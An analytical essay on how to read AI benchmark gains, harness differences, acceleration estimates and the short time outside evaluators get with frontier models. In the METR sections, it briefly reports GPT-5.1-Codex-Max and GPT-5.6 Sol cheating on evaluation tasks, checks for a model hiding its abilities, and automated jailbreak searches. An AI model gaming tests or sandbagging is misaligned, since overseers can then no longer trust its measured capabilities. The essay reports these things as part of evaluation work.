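On the ECI's S-shaped curve, the same gain in ability adds far fewer percentage points near 0% or 100% than around 50%. Log-odds correct for this:

log-odds = ln(score / (1 − score))

On that curve, a given gain in ability adds the same amount to the log-odds of a model's benchmark score. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a score from 1% to 2.7%, from 50% to 73%, or from 99% to 99.6%. The next table applies the formula to three OpenAI flagship models on ARC-AGI-3.

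| Model | Days since the previous one | Score | Step in percentage points | Log-odds | Step in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | – | 0.4% | – | −5.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77 | 7.8% | 7.4 | −2.5 | 3.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56 | 62.7% | 54.9 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

In percentage points, the step to Astra was more than seven times as large as the step to Sol. In log-odds the two steps were equal, though Astra's took three weeks less. A reader who looked only at the percentages would conclude that progress suddenly sped up in September.

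The conversion is rough. An ARC-AGI-3 score measures how few actions a model needs compared with people, not the share of games it solves. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, although people can solve all the games. Very low scores are also unreliable. If GPT-5.5 had scored 0.8% instead of 0.4%, the step to Sol would have shrunk from 3.0 to 2.4.

Converting scores to log-odds doesn't make the four benchmarks agree, either. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose by 5.8 in log-odds in six months, while HLE scores rose by 2.9 in about twenty, roughly a seventh of the pace. HLE covers a very wide range of subjects and difficulties, so a gain in ability probably helps with fewer of its questions at a time. Many of its questions also test knowledge rather than reasoning. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran models on HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 questions of each kind. Claude Opus 5.5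 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning questions, but 58% and 50% on the knowledge questions.

### The same model on two harnesses

A harness is the software that presents a test to a model, passes on the model's actions and determines what the model can remember between actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the developer built for its own model. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning from earlier actions and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

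| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness mattered more than the effort setting. Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The adapter's best run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

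OpenAI had found the likely reason in July, when it investigated Sol's poor score. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth.

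OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings customers get. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing developers and believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses. Either harness can measure the jump from one release to the next, as long as both models use the same one. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW made the same comparison in its launch coverage.

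Like-for-like comparisons still show a large jump. From Sol to Astra, scores rose 55 points on the Standard harness and about 60 points with retained reasoning, from 38.3% to 98.6% at maximum effort. For the retained-reasoning scores, OpenAI tested Sol on the public games and ARC Prize tested Astra on unpublished ones. The unpublished games are probably harder, since Sol scored 7.8% on them and 13.3% on the public ones in the official harness, so the gain with retained reasoning may have been even larger.

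Near 100%, log-odds are no more reliable than percentages. Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. These scores differ by 1.3 percentage points but by 2.7 in log-odds, almost as much as the step from Sol to Astra on the Standard harness. It makes no sense to treat this as a real difference in ability, especially since the lower score came from the higher effort setting.

### More computing power per question

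On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs ten times as much. The much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 36 at maximum effort, one point above Opus at low effort. The top three models are within 3 points of each other on this index, so a change in effort setting can easily look like a new generation of model.

On ARC-AGI-2, the top systems of late 2025 differed in the same way. Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 a task, while a system that had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly refine its answers scored 54% at about $30 a task. Some of that 16-point gap came from spending about 14 times as much per task. The 37.6% score is the fairer baseline for later single models, unless they also cost about $30 a task.

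### Faulty and leaked questions

A wrong reference answer lowers a good model's score more than a bad one's, because the bad model would usually have failed the question anyway. Epoch AI revised FrontierMath in June 2026, fixing errors in 42% of all its problems and reducing Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Astra's 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%, comes from the revised set. The early score of about 5% represented only two or three of the 50 problems, so the corrections could hardly have changed it much. But if a fifth of the reference answers had been wrong, a perfect model would have scored 80% before the revision and 100% after it. The corrections therefore probably explain little of the early rise in scores, but perhaps a good deal of the final rise.

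HLE had similar faults. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a check of all 2,500 questions by experts and AI models, which accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. These two gains are consistent if about a quarter of the questions had such a fault. A model that failed all of those questions and answered the rest correctly would score about 75% on the original exam, so a score of 61% may be four-fifths of the achievable maximum. Some repairs may also have made questions easier by adding missing information.

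HLE's question selection also lowered the first scores. More than 70,000 questions were submitted, and only the 13,000 that several leading models had failed to answer, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, went on to review. Suppose two models can each answer 20% of the submitted questions, and which questions one gets right is independent of which the other gets right. If every question the first model gets right is removed, the first scores 0% on the finished exam and the second still scores 20%. Part of the first jump on a new benchmark may therefore come from testing models that were not used to select the questions.

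Leaked questions, unlike wrong answers, raise scores. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that frontier models had seen some of the problems in the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified during training. If a model can solve 60% of unfamiliar problems and has memorised the answers to 30% of the test, it scores 72%. A predecessor with the same ability and no leaked answers scores 60%, so the 12-point jump comes entirely from memorisation. Scale Labs keeps a private set of HLE questions to detect leaks, but doesn't publish models' scores on it. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its index on tests with private questions or answers.

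### How long a hard benchmark lasts

Dan Hendrycks released the competition maths benchmark MATH in 2021, when the best model scored under 10%. He told Scale AI that few people predicted scores above 90% three years later. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from 5% or less to over 90% in 14 months. ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six months, if one accepts the adapter score.

The change is smaller when measured in releases instead of months. OpenAI released two or three flagships during the three years when MATH scores rose, compared with six during the rise on ARC-AGI-2, seven on FrontierMath Tier 4 and three on ARC-AGI-3. Hard benchmarks now last far fewer months, mostly because new models come out more often. On ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath Tier 4, each flagship accounted for a smaller part of the rise than on MATH.

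Some benchmarks are being replaced before scores on them reach their ceiling. HLE's makers updated a harder version in September 2026 so that researchers could move to it when scores on the original reach what Scale Labs calls the "noise ceiling". Artificial Analysis replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond in October. It also cut 30 of the 70 questions from its physics benchmark, CritPt v2, because seven leading models had answered them correctly every time. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40, which would be 84% on the full set if it also solved the other 30 every time. The launch charts Zvi lists for GPT-6.2 Astra include none of the four benchmarks in the first table.

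It is hard to compare models released several years apart on a single benchmark, because the benchmark may not stay difficult long enough. OpenAI released GPT-5 29 months after GPT-4, twice as long as ARC-AGI-2 or FrontierMath Tier 4 stayed difficult. A test that is hard for a new model can also be too hard to distinguish older ones. In April 2025, o1-mini scored 4.1% on HLE's text-only questions and Claude 3 Opus scored 4.0%, although the two are 10 points apart on the ECI, or about nine months of progress at its recent rate. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-6 therefore requires a chain of linked tests like the ECI's, and an error in any link affects the total.

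## Has progress sped up, or only the release schedule?

Progress on benchmarks has sped up. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen more than twice as fast as before, and more frequent releases account for only a small part of the change. The evidence for a further speed-up since late 2025 is weaker and comes mainly from one company, Anthropic. Researchers still disagree about whether AI is improving as quickly at everyday research work, which is much harder to score.

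### How a busier schedule can look like progress

If a developer's models improve by 12 points a year, switching from yearly to quarterly releases raises its average public score by 4.5 points, because finished work reaches the public sooner.

More releases also bring more chances of an unusually good model. Suppose scores follow a bell curve around a line that rises 12 points a year, and typically fall about 2 points above or below it. With 6 releases a year, the record just after a release is on average about 0.5 points above the line, and with 30 it is about 1.8 points above. Moving from 6 releases a year to 30 would therefore raise the record by an extra 1.3 points through luck alone.

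Both lifts happen only once. When the release interval stops changing, the record climbs at 12 points a year again. Developers would have to keep shortening the interval to maintain a false appearance of acceleration, but the leading companies' flagship intervals have stayed at about two months since late 2025.

Fitting a trend line can add another distortion. Ordinary curve-fitting counts every release equally, so a year with 40 releases has ten times the influence of a year with 4. This can affect which curve seems to fit noisy scores best, though it can't bend the fit when the scores lie exactly on a straight line.

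### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for acceleration on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indices it built itself. One index covers several maths benchmarks. The other is based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine learning problems.

It prepared the data for each measure in four ways. The right-hand column shows which distortion each one reduces.

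| Data | What it includes | Distortion it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Models that beat every earlier one, on their release dates | Weaker models pulling the trend down |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record | Lucky results counting for more than ordinary ones |
| Daily maximum | The best score so far, for every day | Busy months counting for more than quiet ones |
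| Daily interpolation | Straight lines between records, for every day | Busy months counting for more, and frequent releases lifting the average |

Daily interpolation deals with the release schedule most directly, but it still passes through the record scores, so it includes any luck in them. Using named releases avoids most of that luck. Epoch AI reached the same main conclusions with all four approaches.

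Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each set of data. One was a straight line, meaning a constant rate of progress. Another used separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. A third was a line that could change slope once, at whatever date fitted best. The other five curved upwards smoothly, and the steepest reached infinity at a finite date.

A flexible curve nearly always matches past data better than a rigid one, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted scores not used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured how far the curve's predictions missed the later scores. It then repeated this, adding one observation at a time. Its main criterion, chosen beforehand, was the error over the next six months. It also checked whether leaving out single observations or blocks of days changed which curve ranked first.

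Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index. Across the three, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. But on each measure several upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The test is good evidence that progress sped up, but it can't reliably predict how fast progress will be in two years.

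### How much the schedule could explain

Epoch AI refitted the two ECI lines with data from September 2026. The line for non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by 6 points a year, while the line for reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, rises by 14.

On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the older line, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. If the older line had continued, the best model in June 2026 would have scored about 144. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, nearly 19 points more. The two schedule effects in the examples above add up to about 6 points, so more frequent releases can't explain most of the gap. Of those points, only the 1.3 from luck would affect a line drawn through record scores on their release dates.

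Higher spending per question might explain more of the acceleration. Around the time the first reasoning models appeared, developers began to use more computing power for each answer and rely more heavily on reinforcement learning in post-training. Epoch AI can't separate the effects of these changes. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, attribute the gains largely to better training techniques rather than larger training runs. The models became more capable either way, but gains from spending more per question also make each answer more expensive.

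The date of the change is less clear than its size. In an earlier analysis, with data to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier sped up from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, a ratio of 1.85 (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1). It estimated that the change came on 8 April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. The 90% interval for that date ended on 19 August, also before that model.

The method probably caused this, because the earlier analysis required the slow line and the fast line to meet and so couldn't represent a sudden jump. The two lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before o1-mini, when extended backwards from September 2026. A jump in September 2024 can therefore look like a bend that began that spring.

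### Where progress did not speed up

On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted progress best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But the data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so a real change of pace could easily have gone undetected.

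The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and maths, and the maths index shares some tests with the ECI, so they aren't independent evidence of acceleration. Bengio and colleagues found that reasoning models brought the clearest gains in fields like these, where answers are easy to verify. Epoch AI warns that its headline figures may make the acceleration look more general than it is.

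### METR's study inside Anthropic

The public ECI frontier has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024. By that measure, progress has sped up once, unless the doubtful score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 is the start of a steeper trend.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, found signs of another speed-up in Anthropic's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staff numbers, and internal surveys, and they held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

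The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimated speed-up depends on the models and method used.

| Estimate of the speed-up | Result |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
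| All developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Range across METR's other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | about 2 times (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) |

According to Bot Mutiny, METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

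The public ECI suggests a third reason, that Anthropic was catching up. The table uses Epoch AI's September scores and measures each period from one leading model's release to another's. The Anthropic and whole-field series both start with Claude 3 Opus and end with Claude Fable 5. The table splits the Anthropic series at Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and the whole-field series at GPT-5 Pro (October 2025).

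| Best models from | Points a year, early 2024 to autumn 2025 | Points a year, autumn 2025 to June 2026 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9 | 22.4 | 1.7 times |
| All developers | 14.8 | 18.2 | 1.2 times |

In September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 3.1 points behind GPT-5. By June 2026, Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead of OpenAI's best model. About a quarter of Anthropic's gain over those months came from closing that gap and taking the lead. A company can gain this way without the whole field speeding up, and it can't catch up again once it leads.

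### Three unreleased models

The Indian Express lists three of the models in METR's data as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. None was public when METR's report came out. One of them may have become Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released four days later.

According to the news site Infobae, METR said its estimate of 1.9 was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card because it included new unreleased models. The difference is small beside an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and it matters less than the fact that the estimate did not fall.

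One popular explanation for the jump in capability that came with Claude Mythos in spring 2026 predicted that progress would then slow. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought it quite plausible that Anthropic had simply trained a much larger model, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use. That would have brought future gains forward. Zvi argues that the public models alone fit such a one-time step, but that the public and internal models together do not. Three models trained in four months at one company make the explanation less likely, though they can't rule it out completely.

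The unreleased models also show how poorly release dates can track a developer's progress. Model 2 had been finished for at least 97 days by 5 November, longer than Anthropic's average flagship interval of 67 days. If the delay between finishing a model and releasing it always stayed the same, the public record would show the same rate of progress, only later. A changing delay distorts the rate:

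public rate = internal rate × (1 − increase in the delay ÷ time elapsed)

Suppose a company's models improve by 24 points a year internally. If its release delay grows from two months to four over a year, the public sees only ten months of that progress, or 20 points. If the delay shrinks from four months to two, the public sees fourteen months of progress, or 28 points. Changes in the delay can therefore hide a real speed-up or create the appearance of one.

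The result also depends on the end date. The public figure of 1.7 for Anthropic is calculated up to the day it released Fable 5. The same calculation up to 31 August, the day before Fable 5.1 came out, would have given only 1.3, because the public score had not changed for twelve weeks.

### What caused the speed-up at Anthropic

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers rather than by doing research on its own. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

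Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Splitting the doubling into two factors that multiply to 2 gives the same figure, with 2^0.8 (1.74) for AI and 2^0.2 (1.15) for the other causes.

Anthropic's staff report much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them little thought and a company doesn't necessarily speed up as much as its individual employees do. The 12-fold figure could still be consistent with a much smaller overall speedup. If AI made 55% of the work on a new model 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would take about half as long.

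Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the effect from the amount of code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, and in all his economic models coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The assumption about quality seems the weakest, since people tend to produce more of something when it becomes easier to make, including code they would once have thought not worth writing.

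Outsiders can check little of the evidence about causes. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the reply of Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said revealing what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research and said it is hard to know by how much. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also reports some disagreement within METR's team.

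Anthropic's public account had been more cautious. In August it said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. From one indicator in that document, METR calculated 1.97. The public wording was literally accurate, but most readers would have taken it to mean well short of double. METR concluded that the public document understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

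### Data on real research tasks

Naam's data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest. Naam also finds that the length of tasks AI could do inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. *AI 2027* is a 2025 forecast in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Naam says the gap between forecasts and real work is widening.

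OpenAI's October figure, a 46% success rate on its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks, shows how large the gap is. On METR's S-shaped curve, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours should complete roughly 80% to 93% of three-hour tasks, depending on the curve's steepness. A 46% success rate corresponds to a 50% horizon of only about two and a half hours and an 80% horizon of between 8 and 40 minutes.

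This gap does not by itself contradict the claim that progress has sped up. A model that handles 40-hour benchmark tasks but only two-and-a-half-hour real ones is about four doublings behind on real work. If the gap stayed at four doublings, both horizons would grow at the same rate, with real work about fifteen months behind. Naam's claim that the gap is widening therefore matters more than the gap itself.

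### Whether the two sides measure the same thing

The three bodies of evidence differ in almost every respect.

| | Epoch AI | METR at Anthropic | Naam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose models | All developers' | Anthropic's | OpenAI's and Google's |
| Kind of work | Benchmarks, mostly programming and maths | Well-specified benchmark tasks | Researchers' real tasks |
| Comparison | Before and after reasoning models | Before and after October 2025 | Measured growth against forecasts |
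| Result | 2 to 3 times faster | 1.9 times faster | Much slower than forecast |

Naam compares growth with forecasts, while Epoch AI and METR compare it with the past. Real-task horizons could be growing more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted but still faster than in 2023. Showing that growth has not sped up since 2023 would require knowing how well GPT-4 did on OpenAI's internal tasks, but Naam's OpenAI comparison begins in June 2026.

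Four months is also a short period. If the horizon doubled every 110 days, as in METR's latest trend, it would grow 2.2-fold between June and October, compared with 1.5-fold if it doubled every seven months. METR's estimates for single models are often uncertain by a factor of two, so a difference of this size would be hard to detect unless OpenAI's data are much more precise.

Figures from real use can also stay flat while the models improve, because people change what they ask for. Suppose that in June researchers give an agent 80 routine tasks and 20 open-ended ones, and it completes 60% of the routine tasks and 10% of the others, for an overall success rate of 50%. By October it completes 75% of routine tasks and 25% of open-ended ones, but researchers now trust it with 50 of each, so the overall rate is still 50%. OpenAI could test for this by giving its June and October agents the same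 set of old tasks.

The success rate can also overstate what AI can do if researchers keep the hardest problems for themselves and give agents only the ones they expect them to manage.

An agent that often fails can still speed up research. Suppose a task takes a researcher four hours. Briefing the agent and checking its work take 45 minutes, and the agent fails half the time, leaving the researcher to do the task anyway. The task then takes 2 hours 45 minutes on average, so the researcher works 1.45 times as fast. This fits METR's finding that most of the gain at Anthropic came from assistance. It also explains how Lifland and colleagues can put Anthropic five months ahead of *AI 2027* on research speed while Naam finds OpenAI's agents behind the same scenario on task length.

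METR lists reasons to doubt its own figure. AECI relies on tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement at real work, much as Naam argues. Future progress could also be faster than the figure suggests, since automating more of the research could speed it up further. METR adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the apparent speed-up is a return to normal.

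Epoch AI's earlier analysis, which goes back to December 2021, gives some support to the idea that 2023 and early 2024 were a lull that reasoning models ended. From Google's GLaM, one of the oldest leading models in the analysis, to GPT-4, the frontier rose by about 13 points a year, nearly the same as the 14 since September 2024. It was slow only in between. But GLaM's score of 109 has a 90% interval of 89 to 116, so the rate before GPT-4 could have been anywhere from about 8 to 29 points a year, even if GPT-4's own score is exact. METR's main comparison begins in March 2024, so the lull affects it less, although for Anthropic it still includes some of the slow months before reasoning models.

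## How much testing does a model get before its successor arrives?

Outside evaluators now usually get three working days to four weeks with a frontier model before its release. Researchers then have about two months before the same developer releases its next flagship. They can usually keep studying the old model after that, but by the time much of their work is published, few customers still use the model.

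### From months to days

Early testing periods were long. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 in successively larger versions, with 264 days between the first small version and the full model. Outsiders could study each version while OpenAI held back the larger ones. For GPT-4, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, seven months before release. Much of their work was red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Red-teaming of GPT-4o started in early March 2024, about ten weeks before release, and continued for about six weeks afterward.

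*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists what developers and evaluators have disclosed about early access. The dates for GPT-4 and GPT-4o come from this list, as do the testing periods in the table below, which also includes each developer's next flagship. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and SecureBio is an organisation that works on biological risks.

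| Model | Outside evaluator | Access or testing time | Next flagship | Days from release to next flagship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | METR | 6 days | o1, 5 December 2024 | 84 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | about 1 week | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 87 |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days | o3, 16 April 2025 | 48 |
| o3 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 113 |
| GPT-5 | METR | 3 weeks, starting 4 weeks before release | GPT-5.1, 12 November 2025 | 97 |
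| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | under 1 week | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 56 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 2 weeks | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | 1 week | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | 70 |
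| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | 1 week | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days | GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 July 2026 | 77 |

Miclchen compiled the list with Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked it. The two figures for o3 are OpenAI's and METR's. OpenAI (2025) put METR's work at 15 days in its system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a model, while METR counted three weeks. Many other models had outside testers but no published duration, so the table may not be typical of the industry. Still, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also describes access more than a few weeks before launch as rare.

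In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days with its models, when it had once given them months. The dates are broadly consistent with this, although the seven months before GPT-4's release are counted from when OpenAI began recruiting experts, and OpenAI didn't say how long each expert had the model.

By the dates in the table, METR had at least twice as long with o3 as with o1-preview. TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* incorrectly reported that METR had notably less time for o3 than for o1. All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, carries a later clarification that METR had not meant this.

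Testing time had already fallen to days by September 2024, when o1-preview came out four months after GPT-4o, so shorter release intervals can't be the main cause of the drop. A developer with several models in progress can also test each one for longer without releasing less often. If a company that releases a flagship every 67 days added four weeks of outside testing to every model, its next release would come after 95 days, and the interval would then return to 67. The public model would trail the internal one by an extra 28 days, or about 1 ECI point at the recent rate of progress.

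### What METR did in two weeks

METR published a dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released on 19 November 2025.

| Date in November 2025 | What happened, according to METR |
|---|---|
| 4 | METR received an early checkpoint, a saved version of the unfinished model |
| 5 | It received a version with visible reasoning and sent OpenAI a list of questions about the model |
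| 7 | It received a newer checkpoint |
| 10 | OpenAI answered the most critical questions |
| 11 | OpenAI said the newer checkpoint was the final one |
| 12 | OpenAI said a bug might have affected the results, so METR should ideally repeat its tests |
| 14 | METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report |

METR's published report uses only results collected after the bug notice, except where it refers to the early checkpoint. So although METR had two weeks of access, it had two days of usable testing before its preliminary report and one week of usable testing before the release.

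METR ran the model on 170 tasks and estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. A monitoring program flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and METR's staff read them and confirmed 14. They also recalculated the horizon without seven faulty tasks and gave the model two projects that would take a programmer more than 20 hours. The model failed both projects on every attempt.

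METR couldn't run its own agent software and OpenAI's on the same tasks, so it couldn't fully compare them. It checked only 81 transcripts for signs that the model was hiding its abilities, and it didn't assess the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers and users intend. It also relied on OpenAI's statements about the model's training without verifying them.

METR partly made up for the short testing time by estimating how capable OpenAI's models might be six months later. It extended the time-horizon trend and allowed for OpenAI having equally capable models internally 60 days before releasing them. The worst-case estimate for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, which METR judged still too low to pose the dangers it was assessing. The forecast stays useful after the next model arrives, as long as the trend holds.

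The forecast is hard to check because METR has no reliable figure for a later OpenAI model. In June 2026, its standard method produced an estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, below the April worst case. But METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Leaving out the cheating runs raised the estimate to 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. METR relied on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol wasn't far beyond existing models. A few more weeks with Sol would probably not have helped much, since METR mainly needed longer tasks that are harder to cheat on.

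### What a short test leaves out

According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), evaluators with little time can use simple prompts and basic red-teaming to find obvious weaknesses. With three weeks or less, they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build special software for the model or repeat failed runs. The paper assumes that the number of staff stays the same, so a larger team might do some of this sooner.

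Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Only GPT-5's testing period in the table could meet that minimum. METR first had access on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before release, but it shared preliminary results after 17 and its access may have ended before release. The UK AI Security Institute had three business days with Claude Opus 4.6, 15% of the recommended minimum.

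Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, received a checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the release, and another on 26 January. It concluded that the necessary experiments would take significant time to develop and declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February without one from Apollo.

The kind of access evaluators get matters as well as the number of days they have. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outsiders often get only API access, so they can't inspect the model itself. Developers also often refuse to promise that they won't train on the test data. If a developer did train on it, the next model's training data might include the questions, and the evaluators would need to write new ones in the short time before its release.

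Developers can shorten some of their own testing by running it on many chips at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards on many different subjects. That would take one chip about 80 years, but 10,000 chips could finish in about three days. Calendar time is therefore a poor measure of how thorough an automated search was. It matters more for work that depends on people, such as designing a new experiment or deciding whether a strange result is a fault in the test.

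Checking a forecast against real use also takes time. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each and counted the unsafe ones. From those counts it predicted, for example, that Sol would break the harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies. OpenAI had made similar forecasts for GPT-5.5, but couldn't fairly compare them with real use because it had changed the method by the time it released the next model.

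### Outside studies after release

The dates in METR's list of its model reports show when independent studies came out relative to the release of successor models. Seven of the reports, including those on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5, came out on the day outsiders could first use the model, so METR did that work before release. The next table shows five models for which METR published a report or result after that day. For Opus 4.5, the table uses a time-horizon estimate posted no later than 20 December 2025.

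| Model | Released | METR's publication | Days after release | Successor | Publication relative to successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 7 August 2024 | 86 | o1, 5 December 2024 | 120 days before |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 30 October 2024 | 132 | upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 October 2024 | 8 days after |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 4 April 2025 | 39 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 48 days before |
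| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | by 20 December 2025 | 26 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 47 days before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 35 | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | 35 days before |

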